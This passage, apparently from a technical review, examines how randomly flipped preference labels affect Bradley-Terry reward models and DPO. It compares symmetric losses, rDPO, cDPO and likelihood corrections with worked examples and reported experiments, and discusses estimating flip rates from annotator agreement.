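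If the learned gaps are enormous instead, the new model always produces A and its expected true reward is 1.1. But the penalty for moving so far from the starting model is 2.3, which leaves a score of −1.2. Leaving the model alone would have scored 0.70, and training on the true rewards would have scored 0.85. The enormous gaps are the more relevant case for the sigmoid loss, because training with it keeps widening the gaps as long as that lowers the loss. Developers can compensate for an overall scale by changing β, but not for a distortion that differs from pair to pair.

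### Digits with flipped labels

Nishimori and colleagues first tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Each digit's value is its true reward, so the rewards of a 7 and a 5 differ by 2, and the Bradley-Terry model generates the label from this difference. They flipped a share of the labels at random and trained a small image network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes through the data. They then counted how often the network gave the larger digit the higher score on 1,000 new pairs, and averaged the results over five runs. The second column of the table shows how many training labels would favour the larger digit if all digits were equally common.

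| Flip rate | Correct training labels | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Sigmoid | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.4% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.1 | 83.1% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 76.9% | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.2 | 74.9% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| 0.3 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% | 82.2% |
| 0.4 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 68.8% | 70.8% |

When labels are flipped, the sigmoid and ramp losses do much better than the logistic and hinge losses, by about 15 percentage points at a flip rate of 0.3. The logistic and hinge results stay within about two points of the share of correct training labels. We would expect this from a network that memorised its training labels and judged each new pair by a similar training pair, without averaging out errors. Memorisation is plausible after 100 passes over only 10,000 pairs.

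If so, the experiment provides little evidence about the displaced minimisers in the theory. Every digit is compared with every other about equally often, so with unlimited labels the logistic loss would also rank the ten digits correctly. The bounded losses more likely do better in this test because models trained with them memorise wrong labels more slowly, which the losses' flat tails would naturally explain.

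The unhinged loss has the lowest accuracy without flips, at 77.7%. Its tendency towards two scores explains this almost exactly. The digits 5 to 9 win more comparisons than they lose, so their scores should rise to the experiment's upper limit of 20, and the scores of 0 to 4 should fall to the lower limit of −20. Of the pairs with different digits, 55.6% have one digit from each group, and the network would rank these correctly. If it guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 77.8%.

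### Language models with flipped labels

For a more realistic test, Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, for one pass on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. People labelled the pairs in Anthropic HH, and GPT-4's ratings determined the labels in UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's response to each of 1,024 prompts was more helpful than a reference response. The table gives the percentage of wins.

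| Method | HH, no added flips | HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

At 40% flips, the sigmoid loss beats ordinary DPO by 2.5 points on HH and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. But it already leads by 1.3 and 3.0 points without added flips, so roughly half of its lead doesn't come from resistance to them. That part may come from resistance to errors in the original labels, or the sigmoid loss may happen to suit the single learning rate and β that all methods shared. The ramp loss helps on UltraFeedback but has no advantage over DPO on HH at 40% flips. The significance tests don't show how much the results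 would change if training were repeated, because the ten random seeds behind each average vary only the generated responses.

The ROPO loss comes from *ROPO* (2024), which reports that win rate drops by up to 4% when 40% of labels are flipped. That result is for a method that also includes a form of rejection sampling, while Nishimori and colleagues used only the loss, a mixture of the logistic and sigmoid losses. At their setting, the sigmoid part has 14 times the weight of the logistic part, which probably explains why the results resemble those of the sigmoid loss.

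The comparison with rDPO is harder to interpret. This is the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, which uses a known flip rate to correct the loss. The correction subtracts a multiple of ℓ(−z):

((1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)) / (1 − 2ε).

The list of baselines in the appendix by Nishimori and colleagues gives the correction with a plus sign instead of a minus, although a proof later in the appendix has the minus. With a plus sign, the formula is a rescaled version of cDPO, which treats every label as wrong with probability ε. On labels that already contain flips, it has the same effect as flipping labels at random a second time. At ε = 0.4, this would raise the flip rate from 0.4 to 0.48.

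The plus sign may only be a misprint. The same list gives cDPO with its two weights swapped. Without added flips, that formula would train the model to prefer the rejected responses, yet cDPO wins 84.3% of the time on HH, almost the same as DPO, so the experiment can't have used the printed formula. The ramp loss in the sample code also has twice the slope of the printed version, though both are symmetric. We can't tell from the win rates which sign the rDPO runs used, because DPO, cDPO and rDPO are all within about a point of one another at 40% flips.

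The results support the sigmoid loss over ordinary DPO in this setting, but its lead over rDPO is weak evidence until someone repeats the comparison with the minus sign. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, makes the more modest claim that the method's performance is "competitive or higher" compared with existing robust methods when noise is high.

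## Does the Bradley-Terry loss itself keep the ranking?

The guarantee for symmetric losses doesn't cover the usual logistic loss. Long and Servedio's four-pair example shows that flips can make the logistic loss fail to keep the ranking when the labels had no randomness before flipping. When labels follow the Bradley-Terry model before flipping, whether the loss keeps the ranking depends on which pairs the annotators compare and how often.

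### Flips change the link function

After flipping, the better response in a pair with reward gap Δ wins with probability p̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ). This is a link function too, but it levels off at 1 − ε, while σ climbs all the way to 1. The logistic loss still assumes σ. Its expected value for a single pair is lowest when σ of the learned gap equals p̃, so the gap it fits is the log-odds of p̃:

fitted gap = log(p̃ / (1 − p̃)) = log( ((1 − ε)exp(Δ) + ε) / (ε exp(Δ) + 1 − ε) ).

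| True gap | Fitted gap at ε = 0.1 | at ε = 0.2 | at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2.5 | 1.65 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| very large | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The fitted gap always has the correct sign. Small gaps shrink by the factor 1 − 2ε, which is the slope of the formula at zero. Large gaps shrink much more, because the fitted gap can never exceed log((1 − ε)/ε). At a flip rate of 0.1, a gap of 0.2 loses a fifth of its size and a gap of 6 loses almost two thirds. (Experiments on real preference data, described later, measure this shrinkage.)

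Random flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so the fitted gaps no longer add up, whereas shrinking every gap by the same factor would not change the ranking. Suppose B is 2.5 above Y and Y is 2.5 above X, so B is 5 above X. With ε = 0.1, labels that compare B with X directly give a fitted gap of 2.14, while the two smaller steps give 1.65 each, or 3.31 in total. At any flip rate between zero and one half, the fitted gap grows more and more slowly as the true gap increases, so the fitted steps always add up to more than the gap fitted from direct comparisons.

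A reward model gives each response one score, so the gaps between scores have to add up, and the model can't match all three of these fitted gaps at once. The mismatch is slight when the responses are close in quality. For example, the fitted gaps for two steps of 0.5 add up to 0.79, while the fitted gap for a single step of 1 is 0.78.

### When every response meets the same opponents

The compromise keeps the correct order if annotators compare all pairs equally often. Suppose that there are N responses to a prompt and that the reward model can give each one any score s. Write p̃(i, j) for the probability that a label favours response i over response j. At the minimum of the expected logistic loss, its slope in each score is zero, which means that for every response i

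Σ σ(s(i) − s(j)) = Σ p̃(i, j),

where both sums run over all the other responses j. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for i when it meets each of the others once, and the right side is the number that the labels give it.

Adding 1/2 to both sides gives the left side its j = i term, since σ(0) = 1/2. The left side is then F(s(i)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − s(j)) over all N responses. F is increasing and the same for every response, so one response has a higher learned score than another exactly when it has more expected wins.

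Suppose response i has W(i) expected wins without flips. A flip rate ε below one half changes this number to (N − 1)ε + (1 − 2ε)W(i), which keeps the responses in the same order. W(i) + 1/2 is the sum of σ(r(i) − r(j)) over all N responses j, including i itself, so W(i) increases with the true reward r(i). The learned scores therefore still rank the responses exactly as the true rewards do.

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by their average win rate against the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training follows this rule even when labels depend on "hidden context" (information that the reward model doesn't receive). The paper notes that Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) had explored similar results without hidden context.

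The pairs don't have to be equally common. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same language model, as they usually are in preference data, each response is still compared with the same mix of opponents, and the proof works with each opponent weighted by its probability. But the proof also assumes unlimited labels and a score for each response that can be set independently of the others, and neither assumption holds for a real reward model.

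### When the reward is linear in the features

A reward model that scores responses by their features can still recover the correct ranking if the features have a suitable distribution. *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) studies the case where the outcome depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum, but the statistician assumes the wrong link function. The estimated weights converge to the true ones, up to a common factor, under three conditions. The loss must be convex, as the logistic loss is, and its expected value must have a proper minimiser. The inputs must also satisfy a condition that holds when they have an elliptical distribution, such as the multivariate normal.

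For pairs, let x be the difference between the two responses' features and w the true weights, so that the true gap is t = w·x. The weights v that minimise the expected logistic loss satisfy

E[(σ(v·x) − p̃(t)) x] = 0.

If x has an elliptical distribution centred on zero, then among pairs with a given gap t, the average of x is t times a fixed vector u. Trying v = cw turns the condition into u times a single number, and that number is zero when

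E[t σ(ct)] = (1 − 2ε) E[t σ(t)].

The left side is zero at c = 0, increases with c, and exceeds the right side at c = 1, so some c between 0 and 1 solves the equation. Because the loss is convex, cw minimises it. The learned reward is then a scaled-down copy of the true reward, so it ranks all responses correctly, including those no annotator has compared.

Random presentation order centres the differences on zero, but they need not be elliptically distributed. A feature that is either present or absent, such as a correct final answer, can't give normally distributed differences. In Long and Servedio's dataset, the differences point in only three directions. The theorem also assumes fixed features, whereas a neural network usually learns its features from the same labels.

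### A chain of comparisons that reverses the ranking

The logistic loss can also rank two responses wrongly when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model before flipping, the reward model can score each response independently, and there is unlimited data. Suppose annotators compare only three pairs among four responses: A with X, X with Y, and Y with B. The true rewards are 6 for A, 5 for B, 2.5 for Y and 0 for X, and the flip rate is 0.1.

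| Pair | True gap | Wins without flips | Wins with flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over X | 6 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 2.18 |
| Y over X | 2.5 | 92.4% | 83.9% | 1.65 |
| B over Y | 2.5 | 92.4% | 83.9% | 1.65 |
| A over B | 1 | never compared | never compared | −1.13 |

With four scores to adjust and only three gaps to match, the model fits each compared pair exactly. If X's score is set to 0, A scores 2.18, Y 1.65 and B 3.31. This places B 1.13 above A, although B's true score is 1 below A's. Without flips, the fitted gaps would be 6, 2.5 and 2.5, and A would have the highest score.

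The reward model correctly orders every pair that annotators compared. It misorders A and B, which they never compared, because it ranks them by adding up gaps. B's lead over X is the sum of two moderate gaps, which flips shrink only a little, while A's lead over X is one large gap, which they shrink a lot.

In this chain, any flip rate above about 0.5% reverses the ranking of A and B. Without flips, A loses to X in only 0.25% of comparisons, so even rare flips multiply its defeats, and minimizing the logistic loss then gives a much smaller score gap between A and X. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) analyses this sensitivity for preference models in general. In its example, k beats j 2% of the time in both of two models, but i beats k 99.99% of the time in the first and 98.01% in the second. The Bradley-Terry formula then implies that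 i beats j 99.5% of the time in the first model and 50% in the second.

Less lopsided pairs can also cause the reversal if A and B are closer. If A is 3 above X, and B is 2.8 above X in two steps of 1.4, then A is truly 0.2 better than B, but at ε = 0.1 its fitted score is 0.28 lower.

Comparing A with B directly helps only if annotators do it often enough. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that Bradley-Terry training minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the model can match every pair and the weights don't matter. With flips, comparing A with B closes the chain into a loop, and no set of scores can match all four pairs, so the fitted scores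 depend on the weights. If all four pairs are equally common, A scores 0.52 above B. But if fewer than about 7% of the comparisons are between A and B, and the other three pairs are equally common, B still scores higher than A, even with unlimited data in which A wins 68% of their direct comparisons.

### Why a different loss doesn't help

A symmetric loss preserves the direction of each compared pair, but those directions alone don't determine the order of A and B. A beats X, B beats Y, and Y beats X, but A and B are never compared. Under the ramp loss, for example, the risk is lowest whenever A and Y each score at least 1 above X and B scores at least 1 above Y. If X scores 0, Y scores 1 and B scores 2, then A can score 1 or 3, which puts it below or above B. The theorem of Nishimori and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that every pair has a positive probability of appearing.

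The difficulty lies in the labels themselves. Suppose that in another dataset nobody flips any labels, and the true gaps are 2.18, 1.65 and 1.65. The three pairs then produce exactly the same win rates as before, but now B really is better than A. No training method can tell these two situations apart without further information, such as the flip rate. (A likelihood that includes ε would recover the original gaps.)

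Held-out labels for the same three pairs can't reveal the error either, because the reward model predicts those pairs' win rates perfectly. To find the error, one would have to compare A with B, or compare B with X and see that the gap is 2.14 rather than 3.31.

### What this means for language-model data

Preference datasets are even sparser than this chain, typically with only N/2 comparisons for N responses. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the longer preprint of their conference paper. A reward model therefore has to rely on features that many responses share.

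The reversal can also happen when the reward model adds up weights for separate features. Suppose that a correct answer adds 6 to a response's true score, a clear layout adds 2.5 and a polite tone adds 2.5. The two responses in each training pair differ in just one of these features, and each response appears only once. At a flip rate of 0.1, the fitted weights are 2.18, 1.65 and 1.65. The reward model then gives a wrong answer that is clear and polite a higher score than a correct answer that is neither, 3.31 against 2.18, although their true scores are 5 and 6.

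Pairs like these could arise if developers build a dataset by editing one aspect of a response at a time. But under ordinary sampling, if each feature is independently present in half of the responses and the two responses in a pair are independent draws, the fitted weights are about 2.3, 1.0 and 1.0. These are close to the true proportions, so the correct answer still ranks higher. The feature differences aren't elliptically distributed here, which suggests that moderate departures from Li and Duan's condition don't necessarily change the ranking.

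Pukdee and colleagues measure connectivity, which is how well a set of comparisons covers the differences that matter at test time. They trained linear reward models on features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested all the models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Accuracy |
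|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |

The two datasets with low connectivity also have the lowest accuracy. But the datasets also differ in subject matter and label quality, and four are too few to separate these influences. Pukdee and colleagues also recommend large reward gaps, because a moderate estimation error is then less likely to reverse a pair's ranking. Random flips complicate this advice, since they distort large gaps the most. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are relatively close in reward, because errors in probabilities near 0 or 1 are magnified when the probabilities are converted into reward gaps.

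### Order consistency and the classifier alternative

Choosing the best response requires only a correct ranking, so Sun and colleagues propose training for order consistency, which they measure by how often a model's ordering agrees with the annotators' labels. They prove that high agreement with the labels implies high agreement with the true order, but the proof requires a model to agree with more than 85% of the labels. If at least 15% of labels are randomly flipped, no model can reach that level on new labels, even when the better response is obvious.

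One alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss treats each response in a pair as a separate training example, labeled "won" or "lost". An ordinary classifier learns to predict a response's chance of winning without using the opposing response, and the log-odds of this prediction serve as the reward. This lets developers use standard tools such as LightGBM, which builds ensembles of decision trees.

The classifier's target is the average win rate, which also ranks responses in the proof above. If every response to a prompt faces the same mix of opponents, flips change the win rate from W to ε + (1 − 2ε)W and preserve the order. A flexible classifier with unlimited data would therefore rank the responses correctly. If some responses face stronger opponents than others, it can rank them incorrectly even without flips, because it cannot account for the opponent.

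Sun and colleagues ran experiments with six base language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using existing reward models as simulated annotators. They trained new reward models on 40,000 comparisons, used each one to pick the best of 500 responses, and scored the chosen responses with the reward model that had served as annotator. The Bradley-Terry models did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance dropped less as the error rate rose towards 38%.

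These results are weak evidence about random flips, because all the wrong labels came from choice randomness. Such labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with rescaled rewards, so with unlimited data the logistic loss would have recovered the correct ranking at every error rate. The classifiers' advantage must come from how the methods perform with limited data, or from how well each model and its training suited the task.

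Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts, which links parts of the data that are otherwise separate. This improved the learned rewards, especially when the two responses to the same prompt were of similar quality. But their annotator was a reward model that scores every response on one scale. People may find it much harder to judge whether a poem is better than an answer to an unrelated coding question.

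### Learning without knowing the link

If flips change the link function, one option is to leave the link unknown, as Kallus (2025) does in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* when fitting a language model to preference data. He identifies the rewards up to scale using triples of responses in which all three pairs are compared and the reward gaps vary enough in size. The first two gaps in a triple must add up to the third, and this constraint can be used to estimate how the link distorts them. The chain contains no such triple, so estimating the link wouldn't determine the order of A and B.

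In simulations and a small experiment with the language model Qwen3-0.6B, Kallus finds that DPO, which uses the logistic loss, gets worse as the true link departs from the logistic curve. But the links he tests are flatter than the logistic curve near a gap of zero, whereas random flips flatten the curve at large gaps. The experiments therefore show that the wrong link can hurt DPO, but not how much random flips hurt it.

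Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Sign-SZPO*, improve a policy, the program that chooses actions, without estimating gaps. Their algorithm slightly changes the current policy's parameters in a random direction. Annotators compare the behaviour of the old and changed policies, and the algorithm moves in that direction or the opposite one according to their majority vote. They prove that it converges to a policy that small changes can no longer improve much, up to an error that depends on how well the comparisons can distinguish similar policies. The proof assumes that the link is smooth, increasing and symmetric between the two sides. The link produced by symmetric flips meets these conditions for any rate below one half, so the theorem applies even when ε is unknown.

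They tested the method on two simulated robots with artificial preferences. One set followed the logistic link and the other a linear link, in which the probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. Every method in the table except Sign-SZPO assumed the logistic link for both sets. ZPG is an earlier method by Zhang and Ying that uses the assumed link to estimate the size of each improvement, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the average final return, where higher is better.

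| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

With the wrong link, ZPG's return fell by 22% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by 3% and 2%. Zhang and Ying explain that ZPG still usually moves in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. The reward model did badly even when the link was correct, so its results don't show the effect of a wrong link.

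Sign-SZPO avoids the problem in the chain because it directly compares the two policies it needs to rank. This requires new comparisons at every training step, so Sign-SZPO can't correct a reward model trained on a fixed dataset.

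## Can the loss be corrected for a known flip rate, and can the rate be estimated?

In the chain of comparisons, no training method could order two of the responses correctly without extra information, such as the flip rate ε. If a developer knows ε, either of two changes to the loss recovers the true reward gaps, given unlimited labels and a model that can represent those gaps. A third change, label smoothing, also uses ε but moves the fitted gaps further from the true ones.

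### A loss that is right on average

In 2013, Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues proposed a corrected loss for ordinary classification. Its average over the random flips equals the original loss on the unflipped label. Suppose that a pair's label would give a margin of z before flipping. The recorded label then gives z with probability 1 − ε and −z with probability ε, so the corrected loss c has to satisfy

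(1 − ε)c(z) + εc(−z) = ℓ(z).

The same equation must hold with −z in place of z. Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes c(−z). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the result is

c(z) = ((1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)) / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2 and a margin of 1, the corrected loss is −0.02 for an unflipped label and 1.65 for a flipped one. Their average, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.313, the ordinary logistic loss at a margin of 1.

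Chowdhury and colleagues applied this correction to DPO and called the result robust DPO (rDPO). The same formula works for a separate reward model.

For the logistic loss, ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, so the correction simplifies to

c(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

This loss is the ordinary logistic loss minus a linear term, so it is still convex. Its expected value on flipped labels equals the expected logistic loss on clean labels. With unlimited data, minimizing it therefore gives the correct ranking in the chain and in Long and Servedio's four-pair dataset.

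The straight line creates a problem when data are limited. The ordinary logistic loss never drops below zero, and widening an already large margin barely lowers it, but the corrected loss falls without limit as the margin grows. At ε = 0.4, each recorded label pushes the two scores apart with a slope of at least 2 at any margin, while the slope of the ordinary loss is only 0.007 at a margin of 5.

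Ordinary training in effect sets a target of 100% for the predicted win probability of the recorded winner. The corrected loss raises that target to (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is 133% at ε = 0.2, and sets the loser's target to −33%. If a pair has many labels, these impossible targets average out to a sensible probability. But preference datasets usually have one label per pair, and a network flexible enough to fit each pair separately can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by widening every margin, including those of flipped labels. The theorem of Chowdhury and colleagues excludes this by assuming that the weights and scores are bounded. In practice, developers can stop training early or penalise large scores.

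### The likelihood of a flipped label

The alternative is to leave the labels alone and add the flips to the model's predictions. If the model predicts that the recorded winner wins with probability σ(z) before flipping, then the probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z), and the loss is

−log((1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)).

The expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability after flipping equals p̃, which happens exactly when the learned gap equals the true one. Christiano and colleagues (2017) assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives this likelihood with ε = 0.05.

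Unlike the unbiased loss, this loss is bounded on both sides. At ε = 0.2 it stays between 0.22 and 1.61, so a single flipped label can do limited damage, and a network gains little from memorising it. However, the loss isn't convex. At ε = 0.2 it is concave for margins below −0.69, so training may settle at a solution that is only locally best.

### Label smoothing shrinks the gaps again

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It applies label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the recorded winner with 1 − ε:

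(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z).

Chowdhury and colleagues relate label smoothing to the likelihood. The likelihood takes the logarithm of an average of two probabilities, while label smoothing averages their logarithms. By Jensen's inequality, label smoothing gives an upper bound on the likelihood loss, but its minimiser is different. The probability fitted by label smoothing is ε + (1 − 2ε)p̃, so the flips shrink its distance from one half by the factor 1 − 2ε, and the loss shrinks it by the same factor again.

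The table compares the losses at a flip rate of 0.2. The "pull" is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed, so a positive pull means the label moves the scores further in its own direction.

| Loss | Fitted gap when the true gap is 2.5 | Pull at margin −5 | Pull at margin 0 | Pull at margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 1.12 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Unbiased (rDPO) | 2.50 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
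| Likelihood with flips | 2.50 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.30 | −0.19 |

The useful part of label smoothing is the negative pull in the last row, which stops a network from becoming more than 80% confident in any one label and can limit overfitting. But label smoothing doesn't undo the flips, and a flipped label that contradicts the model still pulls almost as hard as under ordinary DPO.

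### How well the corrections work

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on film reviews. They used GPT-2 large, a small language model, already fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. They gave it the first 20 tokens of a review and had it write four continuations. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for positive reviews. They kept only pairs of continuations whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and trained on 10,000 pairs in batches of 16. The table gives the mean reward of the trained models' reviews.

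| Method | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The standard deviations suggest that nearly every review scored close to 0 or 1, so about one in eight reviews from the final DPO model was negative. rDPO's score didn't drop during training, but training lasted only 1,000 steps, or 1.6 passes through the data, which left little time to memorise flipped labels. The task is also unusually easy for a loss that responds strongly to every label, because all the pairs differ in the same quality and the model loses no reward by taking that quality too far.

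They also trained separate reward models on the flipped labels and used them for reinforcement learning. The mean reward was 0.78 with the logistic loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. Label smoothing therefore helped here, although it hurt in DPO.

The flip rate in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data is unknown, so the rDPO paper tested values of the assumed rate ε from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO then improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. This comparison somewhat favours rDPO because ε was tuned only for that method, using part of the test set.

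Luo and colleagues obtained the same order in October 2026. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and gave both corrections the true rate of the added flips. A reward model then compared each trained model's responses with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels, so a score of 50% means the flips did no harm.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
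|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| cDPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |

These scores are after two passes through the data. rDPO recovers most of the drop in score at 10% flips but only about a third of it at 30%. Some of the remaining drop is unavoidable, because flipped labels carry less information even when the loss function is correct. But two methods that weight each comparison separately, without being given the flip rate, scored about 54% or higher at every flip rate. They also beat ordinary DPO by 3 to 4 points on the original labels, so only part of their lead comes from handling the added flips.

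Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, found no benefit from rDPO over DPO. They trained two larger models on multilingual conversations with 40% of the labels flipped. DPO won 58.0% and 60.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, and rDPO won 57.4% and 59.9%. These differences are too small to show that rDPO is worse, but an improvement as large as the one on film reviews would have been obvious.

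Some published comparisons involving rDPO or cDPO are hard to interpret without checking the code, because the papers mix up the two formulas. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) and the appendix by Nishimori and colleagues both give the label-smoothing formula, with its plus sign, for rDPO. Fujisawa and colleagues print rDPO correctly but give cDPO a minus sign, which makes it the same as rDPO apart from a constant factor.

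The corrections may improve the size of the reward gaps more than the ranking. Luo and colleagues simulated rewards that were linear in the features, with random flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and tuned each method on clean validation data. The relative error in the learned weights was 0.63 for the logistic loss, 0.41 for the unbiased loss and 0.39 for the likelihood. But the angle between the learned and true weights, which determines the ranking, was 0.383, 0.383 and 0.374, so almost all the improvement was in scale. Li and Duan's theorem predicts this pattern for suitable feature distributions, under which the logistic loss already finds the right direction.

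Neither the likelihood nor the unbiased loss is clearly better in general. The likelihood did slightly better in that simulation, but Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *CleanRM*. They trained reward models on flipped labels for single responses and compared the two losses using the same estimated flip rates, which varied between responses. The unbiased loss explained 80% of the variance in the true labels on one safety dataset, compared with 74% for the likelihood, and the order was similar on two other datasets. They stopped training when validation performance stopped improving, which would limit the unbiased loss's tendency to overfit.

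### What agreement between annotators reveals

In these experiments the researchers usually knew ε because they had flipped the labels themselves. With human labels, a natural place to look for it is disagreement between annotators. Suppose that one response in each pair is definitely better and that two annotators err independently, each at rate ε. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

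a = (1 − ε)² + ε², which gives (1 − 2ε)² = 2a − 1.

If they agree on 73% of pairs, 1 − 2ε is the square root of 0.46, or 0.68, and ε is about 0.16. (Measured agreement rates come later.)

The calculation assumes that annotators would always pick the better response if they made no mistakes. In the Bradley-Terry model, they would also disagree about close pairs. Replacing 1 − ε with p̃ and averaging over pairs gives

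2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)² × the average of (2p − 1)².

The agreement rate determines only the product, so many combinations fit 73%. The table shows three, under the assumption that all pairs have the same reward gap.

| Flip rate | Reward gap | Better response wins before flips | Better response wins after flips | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 84% | 84% | 73% |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 92% | 84% | 73% |
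| 0.16 | very large | 100% | 84% | 73% |

The labels have the same distribution in these three cases, so we couldn't distinguish them even with a thousand labels per pair. The annotators would also agree 73% of the time if 46% of pairs were obvious, 54% were toss-ups, and nobody made mistakes.

Agreement between annotators sets an upper limit on the flip rate ε. Close pairs can only lower agreement, so an agreement rate of 73% rules out any ε between 0.16 and one half. This limit assumes that annotators err independently. If both make the same confident mistake, they agree while being wrong, and the true error rate can exceed the limit.

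### Evidence that separates flips from close pairs

The difference shows up on very unequal pairs, where only flips limit the better response's share of the labels to 1 − ε. If one response in a pair gets 97% of the labels, and there are enough labels to make that figure reliable, then ε can't be much above 3% under symmetric noise. If the share never exceeds 90% even on the most unequal pairs, a flip rate near 10% becomes plausible.

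Researchers can measure this ceiling by mixing in pairs with known answers, such as a correct solution to an arithmetic problem and an obviously wrong one. If annotators get 20 of 200 such pairs wrong, the estimate of ε is 10%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The pairs must be easy enough that a careful annotator would never miss them, or the estimate will include choice randomness. They should also look like ordinary pairs, because annotators who recognise a test may take more care. The estimate applies to the rest of the data only if annotators slip equally often on easy and hard pairs, as symmetric noise assumes.

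Repeated labels can also help estimate the flip rate without known answers, if the same responses appear in several pairs. In the earlier chain with ε = 0.1, B beats Y in 83.9% of labels, and Y beats X in 83.9%. A Bradley-Terry model without flips would then predict that B beats X in 96.5% of labels, but B beats X in only 89.5%. A flip rate of 0.1 fits all three numbers. This inference is valid only if the link is logistic before the flips, because another link could produce the same shortfall. It also needs large gaps, since the shortfall is only about 0.4 percentage points for two steps of 0.5.

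If annotators label overlapping sets of pairs, the likelihood can include a separate flip rate for each annotator. Luo and colleagues note that Crowd-BT (2013) does this. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) predicts a rate for each pair from its features (covered in a later section). Pan and colleagues think that rates that vary between examples generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone, and they set aside 5% of their training data as clean labels to estimate them.

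### Estimating the rate from single labels

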